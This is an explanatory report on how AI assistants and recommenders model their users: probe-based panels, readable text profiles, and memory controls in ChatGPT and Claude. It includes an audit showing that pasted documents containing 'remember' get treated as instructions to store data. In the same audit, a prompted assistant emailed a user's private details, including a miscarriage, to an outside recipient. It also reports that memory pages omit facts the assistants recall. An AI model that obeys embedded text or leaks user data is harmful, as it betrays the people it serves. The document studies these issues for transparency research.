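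The numbers also gave more control than the raw activations. Changing them altered Llama's answer about the chosen attribute in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for an equally large change to the raw activations and 13% for a random change. But changing the numbers also altered 37% of the answers about other attributes. A user who sets her gender on a panel like this might unknowingly also change the age or income the network assigns to her. TalkTuner's designers assumed the attributes were independent and list this assumption among its limitations.

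Changing how the network represented the user's intentions also changed whether it refused the same harmful request. So a company could let users see some attributes but would have good reason not to let them set every one.

### A recommender that describes its user in sentences

Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, avoided the need for probes by building a user model that translates directly into sentences. Their recommender uses tags that viewers have given to movies, such as "action" or "twist ending". It converts a user's ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and calculates

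weight of tag A = average rating of movies with A
weight of the pair A and B = average rating of movies with both − weight of A

Suppose a user has rated ten science fiction movies. She liked the three about space exploration (+1) and disliked the other seven (−1). The weight of science fiction is −0.4, and the weight of science fiction paired with space exploration is 1 − (−0.4), or 1.4. The system tells her that she doesn't like science fiction unless it is about space exploration, and names one of the movies as an example. It shows her the five sentences that best combine strong preferences, reliable evidence and coverage of her ratings. If she rejects all or part of a sentence, the system changes the corresponding weight.

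In a study, 122 online workers each rated at least 20 movies and later reviewed the sentences about themselves. They agreed with 57% of the general statements about a single tag but only 34% of those about two tags. The sentences accurately described the weights, which came from people's own ratings, but many of the sentences were still wrong about the person. Liking several movies tagged "australia" doesn't mean someone likes movies because they are Australian. In roughly a quarter of cases, people even disagreed with the example, perhaps because the tags were poor.

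Users' corrections barely changed the quality of the recommendations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for the top ten went from 0.643 to 0.645 when the recommender also used a movie's general popularity, and from 0.499 to 0.484 when it didn't. Neither change was statistically significant. One likely reason is that the system replaced each rejected sentence with the next on its list, which the user hadn't checked and might have rejected too. Balog and colleagues expect their approach to build trust, but they measured agreement with the sentences and the quality of recommendations, not trust.

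They also measured the downside of showing users everything the model uses about them. One version based its recommendations only on the five sentences it displayed. Another displayed the same five but used every preference it had inferred.

| | Uses only the five sentences shown | Uses all inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Without popularity | 0.499 | 0.648 |
| With popularity | 0.643 | 0.670 |

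The gap is small in the second row mainly because popularity accounts for most of the score. Recommending the most popular movies to everyone scored 0.628. When the recommendations depended only on what the system knew about the user, limiting it to five sentences made them much worse. Designers of personal assistants therefore have a strong incentive to use more information than the user can see.

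### A profile that the user keeps

Li, Van den Burg and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models*, put the profile on the user's side. Each user has a personal agent that runs on her own device, or in an environment dedicated to her, and learns a list of interests in plain language. For news, it works like this:

1. A language model looks at each article she has opened and guesses which interests might have led her to it.
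2. The agent groups similar interests and writes a description of each group, such as "Retail Industry and Holiday Shopping".
3. It gives each interest a weight by comparing the articles she opened with those she saw but ignored.
4. The language model sees which articles the profile ranked wrongly and rewrites the profile. The agent repeats this up to ten times and keeps the version that works best.

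The agent scores an article by measuring how similar its meaning is to each interest, multiplying each similarity by the interest's weight and adding the results. Suppose local politics has a weight of 0.6 and football 0.4. An article about the council's plans for a stadium has similarities of 0.7 to local politics and 0.5 to football, so it scores 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.62.

On a measure where guessing scores 50, the agent scored 76.9 for news and 69.6 for books, compared with 71.7 and 66.6 for the best competing system. Readable profiles therefore needn't make recommendations worse. But without the learned weights, the score for news never rose above about 60, so the list of interests alone gives the user only a rough idea of what she will see. The formula also allows negative weights, so an interest on the list could count against the articles that match it, and a user who reads only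 the list would draw the wrong conclusion.

Li and colleagues tested edits by simulating them for 100 users and five topics. After they added an interest, 88% of users received recommendations on that topic. After they deleted the interests related to a topic, 15% still did. They don't report the shares before the edits, so the effect of each edit is hard to judge. Removing a topic can take several deletions. One profile in the paper lists 25 interests, including three slightly different ones about the NFL, the American football league. Users cannot yet state that they dislike something. A designer would also need to stop the agent from relearning a deleted interest from old clicks.

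A profile can also show where each entry came from. *Explaining User Models with Different Levels of Detail for Transparent Recommendation* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that infers researchers' interests from their publications. Clicking on an interest brings up the papers behind it, with the relevant words highlighted, and another button shows how the whole method works. In a study with 31 researchers, opinions of these explanations depended on both the level of detail and the researchers' own characteristics. Sources like these would help users correct a wrong entry by showing which paper or email had led to the error.

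### What assistants let users see and change

By 2026, the leading assistants also kept text about their users. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can read a summary of what ChatGPT may use to personalise answers. They can correct it by typing a correction or by highlighting a passage and changing it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. Some answers come with a list of the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to them. The controls vary by plan and region.

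Deleting information from ChatGPT takes more work. A saved memory is separate from the chat it came from, so deleting one can leave the other in place. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the original chat, and any copy in the summary, her files or a connected app. OpenAI also warns that deletions may not take effect immediately, and it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

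Anthropic changed the memory of its assistant, Claude, in August 2026. Users can now see what it remembers topic by topic and edit or delete any of it (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics*, 2026). By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or political beliefs. Users can allow this, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says they will get a notice each time Claude saves something on one of these topics. Even then, Claude doesn't store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Memory is on by default. According to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, users can pause it or permanently reset it, and each project has a separate memory.

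These controls matter because the assistants save most memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories in its sample without a detectable command from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports the same for 95% of 7,051 memory updates. A user who never reviews her memory page is therefore likely to have a profile she didn't write.

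### Whether the visible memory is complete

OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's summary can omit details and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. In *FORGETMENOT*, an independent study, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tried to measure such omissions. They invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes, and chose unusual values that assistants couldn't easily guess. Posing as these people, they talked to five assistants on free accounts in June and July 2026. They then deleted the chats but kept the memory, and counted the attributes they could find using three methods.

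| Attributes found, out of 83 | On the memory page | By asking "What do you remember about me?" | By asking about each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 |

(The last column combines percentages that the paper reports separately.) Jarin and colleagues report an average gap of about 20% between the memory page and the specific questions, but this is a share of all 83 attributes. As a share of what the assistants could recall, the gap is much larger. Across all five assistants, the memory pages contained only about half as many attributes as the specific questions revealed. Asking an assistant what it remembers was no substitute for the page. Copilot, for example, answered a direct question by saying it did not have the user's birth date, then revealed the date in response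 to a different kind of prompt.

At least some of the missing attributes may come from chats that the companies hadn't finished deleting, rather than from a hidden store. When the researchers deleted the memory as well as the chats and waited 48 hours, Copilot still gave the right value in 23.8% of its answers to specific questions, compared with 24.8% when they had deleted only the chats. For ChatGPT, the figures were 26.7% and 35.0%. Deleting the memory therefore had little effect on what these two could recall. For Gemini and Claude, the figure fell from about 10% to less than 1%. Repeating the test after a month or more would help distinguish slow deletion from hidden storage. The results come from only two invented users, and Anthropic changed Claude's memory soon afterwards.

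Text that a user pastes into a chat can also end up in her profile. In another part of the audit, the researchers pasted in documents containing words like "remember" and asked the assistant to perform a task such as summarizing them. Copilot then stored 65% of the attributes, compared with 40% after ordinary conversations, and Claude stored 47% instead of 31%. If a user asks for a summary of a school's email that tells parents to remember something, the assistant may wrongly treat the reminder as an instruction to itself.

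The audit measured what the assistants could repeat, not what shapes their answers. An assistant might be able to repeat a user's age but never use it, or be influenced by old chats it can't quote. To measure influence, researchers could create accounts with identical memory pages but different histories and compare the advice each one receives. Even a complete memory page would leave out what a chatbot infers from the current conversation. TalkTuner's chatbot adapted to such inferences even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

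A memory page also shows only what is stored now. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) notes that users of AI companions can't see what the system has discarded or whether it has reinforced an entry. ChatGPT partly addresses this by offering a version history for saved memories on some plans. For a model that keeps learning, a list of changes since last week could be more useful than the full profile, and the same could be true of a mail sorter's rules.

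### Choosing between a panel and a profile

Suppose someone asks an assistant for holiday ideas and gets only campsites. Her text profile records that she is vegetarian and likes museums, but neither fact explains the answer. A panel like TalkTuner's might show that the network represents her as having little money. She could change that setting and see whether hotels appear. If the assistant then recommends a steakhouse, the profile is more useful, because it shows that the assistant had the right fact and didn't use it. The panel shows nothing about diet because nobody trained a probe for it.

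When the panel is wrong about her, she cannot tell from the panel alone whether the network's model of her is wrong or the probe has misread it. Changing the setting corrects the mistake in the first case, but in the second it steers a network whose model of her was already right, and the answers she gets may become more stereotyped. She would need to look at how the assistant has been treating her before deciding whether to change anything.

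A text profile avoids this problem because the user can compare each sentence with what she knows about herself. But the profile's influence depends on the system. The recommenders by Balog and colleagues and Li and colleagues calculate their scores from the profile, so an edit affects them. A chatbot receives the profile as text alongside the rest of the conversation, and the network may give it too little weight. The user can test this by removing a sentence and asking the same question again.

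If a company replaces its model, it must train new probes before the panel will work again, because probes work only for the network they were trained on. A text profile can move to the new model unchanged, and its user may assume it will have the same effect, but the new model could interpret it differently. Only the company can build a panel for a closed model, since nobody else has access to the activations, but anyone can keep a text profile and paste it into a chat.

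A company could use probes to check edits to a memory page. If a user deletes a statement that she is retired, a probe could show whether the network still treats her as an older adult because of how she writes. No memory page can show this on its own, because the user sees only that the statement is gone.

### Privacy and discomfort

Five of TalkTuner's 19 participants said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, and six said it could be, particularly when the guesses were wrong. One thought a person with little money might dislike having to set their own status to low. The panel offered only two genders. Chen and colleagues had removed a non-binary category because their generated conversations and the classifiers trained on them confused it with sexual orientation. Some participants asked for finer categories.

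Seven participants worried about privacy, and three of those mentioned targeted advertising. Some of the worry was about the inferences themselves, which a chatbot without a panel would also make. One woman told Chen and colleagues that if the chatbot was going to have a picture of her anyway, she would rather see it and correct it. But a panel does create new risks, because it turns a pattern of activations into a labelled statement that a company could record and that someone looking over the user's shoulder could read. Letting users open the panel only when they want it would reduce the discomfort and the risk of someone else reading it.

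Text profiles carry a greater risk because an assistant can pass them on. In their audit, Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email and prompted it to write to an outside recipient. Its emails disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address and details of a miscarriage. None of the 59 had come up in the conversation. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the profile with the user and sending content providers only a numerical summary of the user's interests. A provider with the same embedding model could probably still guess the main interests by comparing the summary with a list of common interests.

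An assistant that leaves sensitive topics out of memory, as Claude does by default, has less to disclose, but its network can still infer them during a conversation. Someone who finds no mention of her religion or health on the memory page may reasonably conclude that neither affects the answers she gets, and the page gives her no way to find out that she is wrong.
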